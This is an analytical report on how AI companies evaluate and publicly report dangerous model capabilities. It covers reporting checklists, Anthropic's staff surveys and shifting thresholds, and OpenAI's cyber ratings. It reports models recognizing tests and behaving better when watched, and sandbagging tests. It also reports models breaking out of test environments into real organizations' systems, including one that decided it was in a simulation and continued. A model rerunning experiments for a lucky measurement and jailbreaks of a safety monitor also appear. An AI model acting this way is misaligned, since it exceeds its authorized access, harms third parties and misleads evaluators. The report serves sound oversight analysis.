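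The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for the upgraded Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. When asked again, Google said that it had conducted additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher inferred that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start, and that Google had pointed people to tests of the previous model for seven days.

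Google's later publications support the inference. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, a product page, now gives the same 84.6% under the new name, dates it to February 2026 and describes the mode as built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The spokesperson's first reply may have been true in a loose sense, because Google describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as based on Gemini 3 Pro. But the two models differed in ability. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the new model in Deep Think mode scored 1.27 on RE-Bench, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. A human reference solution scores 1. The new model was also better at cybersecurity, though Deep Think mode did not improve this further.

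None of these differences changed Google's conclusion. The company reported a "full evaluation" focused on Deep Think mode, and found the model below its critical capability levels in every area. The model reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, a lower level meant to give early warning, but Gemini 3 Pro had also reached it.

The card dates the results only to February 2026, so it remains unclear when Google ran the tests. If staff finished the full evaluation before 12 February, Google did the work its framework requires and published it a week late. If it launched the upgrade based on the old results and a few additional checks, it probably fell short of its own policy briefly. The spokesperson's first reply fits the second account better, and the follow-up could fit either. Google could have settled this by giving the dates. It had also already published a separate card for an earlier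 version of the mode, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Google revised its framework in April 2026, and the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says the new version makes it easier to understand when and how the company reassesses new model versions.

Google disclosed more about how it ran its commercial benchmarks than about how it ran its safety tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* states that scores are for one attempt unless otherwise noted, that models had eight attempts on a physics test, and that Gemini itself graded some of the answers. The safety table in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card doesn't give the number of attempts, and Google refers readers to the report on the earlier model for more detail. Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict this difference, since outsiders can rerun a coding benchmark far more easily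 than a biology evaluation.

### A standard for reporting, and three reports compared with it

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist of what a model report should contain, written after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The first version covers chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It does not cover red teaming, in which testers search freely for harmful behaviour, or uplift trials.

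STREAM asks a company to connect each test to a threat model, give an example question, and state the number of questions and how it scored the answers. If people graded the answers, the company should describe the graders and report how often they agreed. If a model did the grading, the company should state whether anyone checked it against human graders. The report should also identify the exact model version, the active safeguards and the elicitation methods, and give the number of runs, the uncertainty in the score, and a human baseline or another comparison. The last group of criteria covers how the company interpreted the results, including how long staff had to consider them before deployment and whether staff disagreed about them.

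If some of these details could help an attacker, the company can omit them, show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement. This lets readers distinguish legitimate secrecy from unexplained omission. STREAM deliberately assesses only the reporting, not the quality of the tests.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025. The reports predated STREAM and were among the most detailed then available, so the comparison shows what the more open companies disclosed without a checklist to follow.

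| Model report | Criteria met at least in part | An example of what the company included | An example of what it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | How it had changed a public test from multiple choice to open-ended answers | What an easier answer format might conceal in a virology test |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | Thresholds for individual tests | A sample question from a private 33-question test on biological weapons |
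| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Confidence intervals for a virology test | Human expert scores |

For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one company gave at least the minimum information somewhere in its report, so companies could have improved a good deal by copying one another. The scoring involved judgement, so two analysts assessed most tests independently, all three researchers resolved disagreements together, and the companies had a chance to object.

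For the virology test in the o3 report, OpenAI asked models to choose the single correct answer to each question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have reached its ceiling, and a reader who saw only the first scores would naturally conclude that o3 was no better at solving problems in a virology laboratory. OpenAI disclosed which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so immature science explains this case better than decoupling does.

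In the Gemini 2.5 Pro report, Google compared the model's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken the virology test in the harder format. Readers of the original report could see that the model had improved, but not that it performed at about expert level.

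No company met the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of its elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have changed its conclusion about the model's abilities. Reed and colleagues suggested that companies may withhold elicitation details because these could help attackers or have commercial value, and recommended sharing them with an independent body that could vouch for the work. They also cautioned that three reports on one type of test can't represent the industry.

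Companies have since begun to address some of these omissions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate sections on elicitation and independent testing, and its chapter on biological and similar weapons has a section on whether the model recognized tests or deliberately underperformed. In its May 2026 guide, OpenAI asked outside evaluators to disclose the harness, the tools and safeguards, the number of attempts, the tokens, time and money spent, and their checks for cheating and refusals. Applying the same standard to OpenAI's own system cards would resolve most of the questions about attempts and budgets. Someone would have to repeat the 2025 comparison on current reports to find out whether the new sections supply the missing details or only mention the topics.

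### Models that recognize a test

All of this depends on a model behaving in a test as it would in use, which is no longer a safe assumption. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use and adapt its behaviour. Ferrara cites an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at identifying whether it was in an evaluation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For capability tests, the main worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

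Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging. The model could tell from the setup that high scores might lead its developers to remove the ability being tested or block its release. It still answered 100% of the questions correctly in both versions of a question-and-answer test. However, Apollo's researchers read the model's written reasoning and found moderate or strong signs that it recognized an alignment test in 52% of these runs, and in none of the comparison runs. The high scores show that the model did not underperform on those questions, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do if it did not recognize the test.

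Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, at least in tests of conduct. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo's researchers edited o3's written reasoning. When they removed passages in which the model considered whether it was being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) uses these figures to argue that outside evaluators need to see and edit a model's internal workings. Apollo would benefit from such access, but the experiment supports the narrower point that o3's awareness of being tested made it look better behaved than it otherwise was.

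A model may also recognize a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic found signs of unstated awareness in the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness stated in the reasoning, so an evaluator who read only the reasoning would have missed most of it.

Ferrara groups sandbagging with the Llama 4 case because in both, something distinguishes the test from ordinary use, a change in behaviour is concealed, and the test result is more favourable. But responsibility differs, because Meta chose which version to submit, whereas a model can learn to recognize tests during training without anyone intending it. When a model does this, the published account can differ from how the product really behaves, even though the company tested the right version and described the test honestly.

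### Test environments that were not sealed

In summer 2026 several companies learned that they had been mistaken about the conditions of their own tests. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity runs for similar cases. It found six, grouped into three incidents, in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes them to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environments. Anthropic and Irregular had both thought the environments were sealed, and Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. Meta then disclosed a similar incident, which Reuters' *Meta AI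 model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traces to a configuration error.

Six runs in 141,006 would hardly affect an average score, but the delay in discovering the incidents is more serious. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, and nobody discovered it until the review in July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its models had broken into Hugging Face until a week afterwards. During those periods, the companies could have completed the whole STREAM checklist in good faith and still described the test conditions wrongly. A reporting standard can make a company publish what its staff believe about a test, but someone has to read the logs to check whether those beliefs are correct.

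The incidents also show a risk of testing without safeguards. Anthropic had deliberately switched off its filters and monitoring to measure what the models could do, and it concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have blocked the behaviour. Switching off the safeguards made the tests more informative but also more dangerous, and the tests relied on containment that nobody had properly checked.

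Evaluation awareness had the opposite effect here from the one Apollo found in o3. In a hacking exercise, the model is assigned to attack the target, so if it mistakes a real system for part of the exercise, it has a reason to continue. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its actions would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation and continued. An older model, Opus 4.7, recognized that it had reached a real system and continued anyway, while a newer research model stopped when it realized the same thing. Three incidents under different conditions are too few to show that newer models are safer, as Anthropic acknowledged.

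Anthropic's incidents look more like error than decoupling. The company found all three within two days of starting its review, published them within a week and had little to gain from doing so. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a government tester, the UK AI Security Institute, also reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions during one of the institute's tests, in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute has no product to sell, so commercial pressure can't fully explain the weak control of these tests.

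Anthropic did not look for the incidents until a rival's disclosure prompted it to. The two affected organizations it managed to contact had not noticed anything. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Thorsten Holz credited the companies for reporting the incidents but observed that people outside them had no way to discover or verify what had happened.

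## How test scores become a claim that a model is not dangerous

The claim that a model is not dangerous is easiest to defend when the model fails its tests. If anyone who can do a virologist's work could answer a set of questions, a model that gets them wrong can't do that work. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model may answer every question and still lack something else the threshold requires. As models improved, they failed fewer tests, so companies more often had to explain high scores.

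*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) argues that readers should be able to follow the steps from a result to the public statement about it. One of its examples is OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o. OpenAI set thresholds for persuasive ability before it ran the tests. The voice mode was low risk and text marginally crossed into medium, so OpenAI rated persuasion as medium. Readers could see how the results led to the rating, even if they disputed the thresholds.

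### Biology and cybersecurity claims in 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 biology rule-out for o3 was much harder to follow. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It judged that o3 was close to saturating one, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI nevertheless placed the model below its High threshold, "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. It did not explain how it reached that conclusion from the scores, or what result would have put o3 over the threshold.

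OpenAI could have argued that expert answers on paper do not enable a novice to finish the laboratory work. The later trial with 153 participants would have supported this argument, because it found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on such work. The conclusion may therefore have been right, but the published scores did not establish it. Without a stated rule, readers also could not tell whether OpenAI would reach a different conclusion about a model that scored higher.

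Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key bottlenecks. It mentioned open-ended red teaming, but it gave results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. A model that falls short of "consistently or completely" might also still be dangerous, for example if it sometimes got a novice past half of the bottlenecks.

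Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 might have crossed its biology threshold and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had not. It gave thresholds for many individual tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests determined its conclusions. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but this does little to rule out danger, because a model weaker than a dangerous one can still be dangerous. For an earlier model, Anthropic had said that one of its biology tests was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. It then reported Claude 4 scores below the threshold on the same test without mentioning the earlier warning.

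The cybersecurity claims had similar problems. OpenAI justified its rule-out by saying that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking exercises or solve realistic simulated networks without help. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of the professional exercises, and OpenAI did not say what percentage would be sufficient. Anthropic called network attacks a key indicator and reported that Opus 4 had solved two of four network exercises, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 had solved none. On three larger simulated networks, two of which Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 did "generally" better. Google also gave no threshold, but its model scored low enough to make the rule-out plausible.

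### What a saturated test can still show

Bayes' rule shows why a failed test is so useful to a company that wants to rule out danger, and why a passed one is not. The odds that a model is over a threshold, given a test result, are

odds(over) × P(result | over) / P(result | below).

Suppose evaluators start with a 20% chance that a model is over the threshold, or odds of 1 to 4. They give it a task that a model over the threshold would fail 5% of the time and a model below it would fail 60% of the time. If the model fails, the odds fall to 1 to 48, or about 2%. Now suppose that models have improved, so that 99% of those over the threshold and 90% of those below it would pass. The test has become almost useless, because most models would pass and a pass raises the estimate only from 20% to about 22%.

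A company is therefore correct to dismiss a high score on a saturated test as poor evidence of danger. But that score doesn't show that the model is safe either, so the company needs other evidence to rule out dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic was in this position with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research. One task was to speed up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster, and Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster with an experimental harness. On a separate set of small research projects, Anthropic had chosen a cut-off of 0.6 because it was confident that any model scoring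 lower was below the threshold. Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, and its predecessor had already scored 0.604.

The model had saturated every cybersecurity test Anthropic had, but the company's policy set no formal threshold for cybersecurity, so there was none to rule out. In response, Anthropic promised harder tests and closer monitoring for misuse.

### Sixteen members of staff

With the automated tests no longer informative, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether, within three months, better tools and scaffolding (the harness) could more likely than not turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their own area. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

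Several of those five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, such as that the model could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

In addition to the survey, Anthropic examined how its staff used Opus 4.6 and found a significant number of real research tasks that the model had failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This is better evidence than the survey because it concerns what the model did, but Anthropic did not give the number of these tasks or their share of the total.

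In its Risk Report that month, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR then reviewed the report's section on automated research, and Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems that readers could not have found from the public documents.

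The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. The wording also favored a reassuring result. Anthropic told participants that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model was over the threshold, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

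One of the five staff Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering something different, and counted the missing answer as a no. METR considered the published result inaccurate. It thought Anthropic should have reported that one participant did not answer directly and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

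Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied higher risk, so the conversations could only lower the count. If five of the 16 misread the question or changed their minds after thinking about it, some of the other 11 might have done so too. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of what they said.

### What zero out of sixteen can prove

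Even if the result really had been zero out of 16, and Anthropic had picked the 16 at random, that result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with about one in six of Anthropic's technical staff disagreeing with the company's conclusion. If a share *p* of all its technical staff thought the model met the threshold, the chance of finding none of them in the sample would be (1 − *p*)^16, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 17%.

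The limit also depends on how one counts the disputed answers.

| How to count the answers | Staff who thought the model met the threshold | Highest share of all staff compatible with this (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| As Anthropic reported them | 0 of 16 | 17% |
| Leaving out the missing answer | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| Counting the missing answer as a yes | 1 of 16 | 26% |
| First answers, before follow-up | 5 of 16 | 55% |

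Leaving out the missing answer hardly changes the limit, so the miscount affects the report's accuracy more than its conclusion. The follow-up conversations matter far more than the miscount. But Anthropic had no cut-off for the survey. It wrote only that it would expect many yes answers, across most or all of its research areas, if a model had crossed the threshold. By that loose standard, it could have published the five first answers as its result and still argued for a rule-out.

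The 16 were not a random sample. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, but this time Anthropic deliberately included staff from infrastructure and general research roles. It explained that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use a model can't judge it well. Both concerns are reasonable, and a larger survey that recorded each person's use of the model could have addressed them.

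A bigger problem is that these percentages describe opinions. If all 16 staff had believed there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, all would have ticked "unlikely" and the result would still have been zero. Their answers are also not independent, because they use the same tools and hear about the same successes and failures. If those tools fail to bring out the model's full ability, they may all underestimate it. After running randomized trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, METR doubted that people can accurately estimate such effects on their own work.

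METR also questioned two steps in the argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, reasoning that a model unable to automate it could not automate dangerous work elsewhere. METR thought this was likely but wanted an argument for it. It also noted that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. If models ran every experiment and people only chose the direction, progress might accelerate dangerously even though the answer to Anthropic's survey question was still no.

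### METR's verdict, and how to explain the gap

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought the evidence in the Risk Report did not establish this. Given only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed largely because of its own tests of the model, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any risky field of science.

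METR (2026) published two versions of the review on 8 May and recommends the original, which covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it. The updated version accounts for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, including a clear statement about the missing answer.

METR's agreement gives some reassurance about the model but less about the method, because nobody could have cited months of uneventful public use on the day of release. If Opus 4.6 had been more capable than Anthropic believed, the same survey could have produced the same result, and the company would have learned of its mistake after releasing the model to customers.

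The tests for decoupling described earlier give mixed results here. Anthropic did not fix a cut-off for the survey in advance. But it published unwelcome information, including the five first answers, and called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". That candour counts against the idea that staff were privately much less sure than the system card suggested. However, only a reviewer with confidential access could trace the result back to the answers and find that one was missing.

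The rule-out made little practical difference. For a model over the threshold, Anthropic's policy at the time required a certain standard of security, which was already in place, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it chose to prepare a Sabotage Risk Report on those risks anyway, and METR (2026) reviewed the report separately in March. That choice suggests Anthropic was not trying to avoid the policy's requirements.

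Ordinary error explains part of the gap, but secrecy does not, since a list of answer options could not help anyone build a weapon. The missing answer made the case for safety look slightly stronger, as did another slip that METR found, in which Anthropic left out the word "modest" when describing the improved scaffolding. But an error in the system card made that case look weaker, because it understated how many tasks the model had failed. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had crossed the thresholds on all its main research tasks except a forecasting task. The detailed results show that the model had also failed to write a working compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, passing 66% of the complex tests where the threshold was 90%.

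Immature science explains more, since METR also has trouble measuring the strongest models. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic's next major model has an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. But Anthropic could have offered staff an answer below 50% in its survey without any new science. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write any percentage. The survey is best understood as a means-ends problem, with some avoidable carelessness. Anthropic carried it out and described most of it openly, but it could not support the conclusion Anthropic drew.

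### Thresholds that moved

In one of Anthropic's biology tests of Opus 4.6, experts with doctorates used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18, so fewer failures meant a more helpful model. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. For Opus 4.6 it lowered the threshold to 1.8, saying the new figure better represented the obstacles people face when they try to carry out such a protocol in a laboratory.

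The change did not affect the result, because participants using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures. But it considerably widened the margin of safety, and the trials were not comparable between models.

| Model | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |

The results follow the time allowed exactly. Anthropic acknowledged that the different conditions might explain some of the gap, but it still cited the trial as evidence that Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than its predecessor. With a fourth day, participants might have come closer to the old limit of 4.5.

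Anthropic set a clearer rule for another biology trial, in which twenty molecular biologists wrote plans for new biological workflows, some with the model and some with only the internet. Anthropic would be concerned if the model made a significant difference and at least some participants fully succeeded. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the graders did not broadly consider any plan highly creative or likely to work. A reader may find the rule too demanding, but Anthropic set it before the trial.

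The threshold for help with new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, called CB-2, also changed. In spring 2026, it covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic conceded in its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview that, read very literally, this described the model and many others already, because they made people generally more productive. It said this was not the danger it had meant and that it would probably revise the wording. By late May, the threshold covered models that could replace scarce human expertise, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists.

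The new definition is more precise, and Anthropic published both versions side by side. But it is also harder to meet, and Anthropic introduced it after a model had arguably met the old one. An outsider can't tell from the sequence alone whether the company clarified what it had always meant or adjusted the threshold to keep its models below it. A definition of "significantly help" recorded before the tests would settle this. Without one, readers have to rely on Anthropic's account of what it originally meant.

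### An executive's judgment and a trend line

Mythos Preview was a large step up from Opus 4.6, and Anthropic no longer used automated research tasks as evidence to rule out dangerous capabilities. The company also had a new threshold for automated research, which a model would cross by either replacing Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or roughly doubling the pace of AI progress.

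Anthropic surveyed 18 staff this time. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four thought there was a 50% chance of having one with three months of scaffolding work. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it followed up with the respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it did not follow up. The initial answers were almost the same in both surveys (five of 16 for Opus 4.6, then five of 18), but the headline figure was zero for Opus 4.6 and five this time. Leaving the answers unchanged was more transparent, but Anthropic's only evidence that they were too high was the disputed follow-ups from the Opus 4.6 survey.

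The new rule-out was based mainly on the qualitative judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees Anthropic's safety policy. After talking to employees and observing their work, the officer concluded that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgment, but it gave examples of the model's failures. In one, the model had finished speeding up some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. Such examples illustrate the model's weaknesses, but they don't establish how often it fails or how well it does the rest of a researcher's job.

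Anthropic also introduced a statistical check. It combined many benchmark results into one index, fitted one line to the scores of its earlier models and another to those of its recent ones, and divided the second slope by the first. The result was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic split the data. Anthropic had explained that the check could rule out acceleration caused by AI if progress had not accelerated at all. Progress had accelerated, so Anthropic had to argue that AI was not the cause.

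Anthropic's most direct evidence was interviews with the people behind the recent advances, who confirmed that they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least support in public, because the research was commercially sensitive, but it gave outside reviewers more information. It added that the acceleration had happened while it was building Mythos Preview, so any contribution from AI would have come from earlier models.

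The argument also addressed productivity. Staff estimated that the model multiplied their output by about four, but research also depends on computing power, so progress need not rise by the same factor. Anthropic estimated that the model increased overall progress by less than a factor of two, and that reaching two would take a productivity increase roughly ten times larger than the one it had observed.

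These figures allow a rough check. If progress grows in proportion to researchers' output raised to some power *e*, and it takes a 40-fold rise in output to double progress, then 40^*e* = 2 and *e* is about 0.19. A fourfold rise would then speed up progress by a factor of about 1.3, well below the threshold. But if *e* were 0.5, the same rise would double progress and the model would cross the threshold. The rule-out depends heavily on *e*, which Anthropic did not state in the argument. The fourfold estimate also came from a staff survey, a kind of evidence METR distrusts.

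Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, but held this "with less confidence than for any prior model".

### Arguments from a stronger model

Claude Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model argued that it must be below the thresholds because it was less capable overall than Mythos Preview, which the company had already judged to be below them. Anthropic compared the two models with automated tests, but did not survey its staff again, run uplift trials or have experts test Opus 4.8 on dangerous biology.

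This argument is sounder than the 2025 comparison between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, because Anthropic had judged the stronger model here safe on this point. It also saves time that evaluators could spend on more capable models. But any mistake in the original rule-out carries over, and the new model might also be stronger in some ability that matters. If there is a 10% chance that the first judgment was wrong and a 5% chance that the comparison is wrong, the new rule-out could be wrong up to 15% of the time.

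Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos Preview on two of the biological risk tests. In one, the models had to design DNA fragments that would assemble correctly and evade the screening DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic attributed the gap mainly to its grading software, which it believed had wrongly penalized a reasonable approach that Mythos Preview used. In the other test, the models had to predict how well different RNA sequences would work, and Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 overall to Mythos Preview's 0.768. Anthropic then added a new measure that counted only the most promising sequences, on the grounds that these are the ones a laboratory would make. Mythos Preview was clearly ahead on that measure.

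Both explanations are plausible, and Anthropic did not rely on the DNA test for threshold decisions. But it could have corrected the grading software and rescored both models instead of only offering an explanation. The new measure for the RNA test would be more convincing if Anthropic had chosen it before seeing the scores. Readers also can't tell whether Anthropic examined the tests on which Mythos Preview scored higher as closely as the two on which it scored lower.

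The next model, released within weeks, was more capable than Mythos Preview. Anthropic sold it as Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, and offered it to selected users as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledged that, with no stronger model for comparison, it had to assess the thresholds directly. For AI research, it again relied on what staff saw in daily use and on the trend in its index, which had not steepened further. Anthropic said METR's tests were consistent with this conclusion.

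Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below the CB-2 threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, but called this "much less clear" than for earlier models. The model was weak at coming up with original ideas and recovering from serious errors. However, Anthropic believed the model could probably speed up a well-funded expert team and materially increase its chances of success, and might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. The human trials behind this judgment were small. One involved five teams of three people, and in another, seven chemists used the model and three used only the internet.

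Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 had not crossed the threshold, but it still added filters that restricted access to advanced biological research, and let only vetted users have the model without them. It rated the remaining risk from new weapons as low but higher than for any previous model. A company that thinks its evidence for such a conclusion is weak can take precautions as if the model might have crossed the threshold, which makes the threshold's exact position matter less.

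In August 2026 Anthropic published another Risk Report. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Thezvi's commentary on the report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), noted that the trust with the authority to request an outside review had not done so.

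METR ran a second round of risk-assessment exercises between August and October, and published a separate evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It has also proposed that developers share evidence of how much AI is accelerating the growth of their models' capabilities. Measuring that acceleration could show the risk rising from one model to the next even while every model remained below the threshold.

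## Whether evaluation results change release decisions

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of its stricter ASL-3 standard and, on the same day, the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 with those of its baseline ASL-2 standard, according to their system card. Anthropic thought it had ruled out dangerous biological capabilities in Sonnet 4 but could not rule them out in Opus 4. Because the company, policy and date were the same, the pair comes close to a controlled comparison of how test results can affect release decisions.

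### Protections for a model that might be dangerous

Under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and guarded their weights against opportunistic theft. Under ASL-3, it added filters that check questions and answers, and security meant to stop sophisticated attackers other than states.

Anthropic announced that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed these protections. It applied them because its policy required them for any model that it had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. An inconclusive result was therefore enough to change the terms of the release.

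Anthropic built its AI Safety Level 3 protections because of a forecast, then used test results to decide which model got them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing the standard while its most recent model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require it, because it expected that later models might. Some preparation like this is unavoidable, since nobody can build a reliable filter in the days between a bad result and a launch. But it also meant that acting on the result took fairly little extra work.

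On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, according to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor. It released Opus 4 under the amended standard, and the version history doesn't show whether Anthropic's security would have met the old one.

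### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings

In February 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) connects the tests to the rating much more clearly than OpenAI had for biology with o3. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering serious flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It assigned each skill a test with a threshold. Earlier models had each missed at least one threshold, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. OpenAI could therefore no longer rule out that the model was High, although the results did not prove that it was.

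The differences between models were sometimes small. On CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90% of the time and its predecessor 87%. OpenAI ran each of the 34 problems three times, so the gap is about three runs out of 102. The two models also tied on professional hacking exercises. These two results alone were hardly enough to distinguish the models, and treating the newer one as High was a sensible response to the uncertainty.

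OpenAI added new safeguards because of the rating, including a monitor that blocks dangerous requests and identity checks for people who often do advanced cybersecurity work. It then tested the monitor, and those results had less influence on the release. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which get past a safeguard on many different requests, and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI promised to fix the six but decided they should not block the release, citing its other layers of protection. That decision may have been reasonable, since an attacker would also have to avoid losing their account. But OpenAI did not say how many jailbreaks would have delayed the launch.

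The strongest evidence that tests can affect OpenAI's plans comes from a later model, Astra. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

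By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers, so it built a new test from recent flaws, which Astra solved using two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and at first limited its advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

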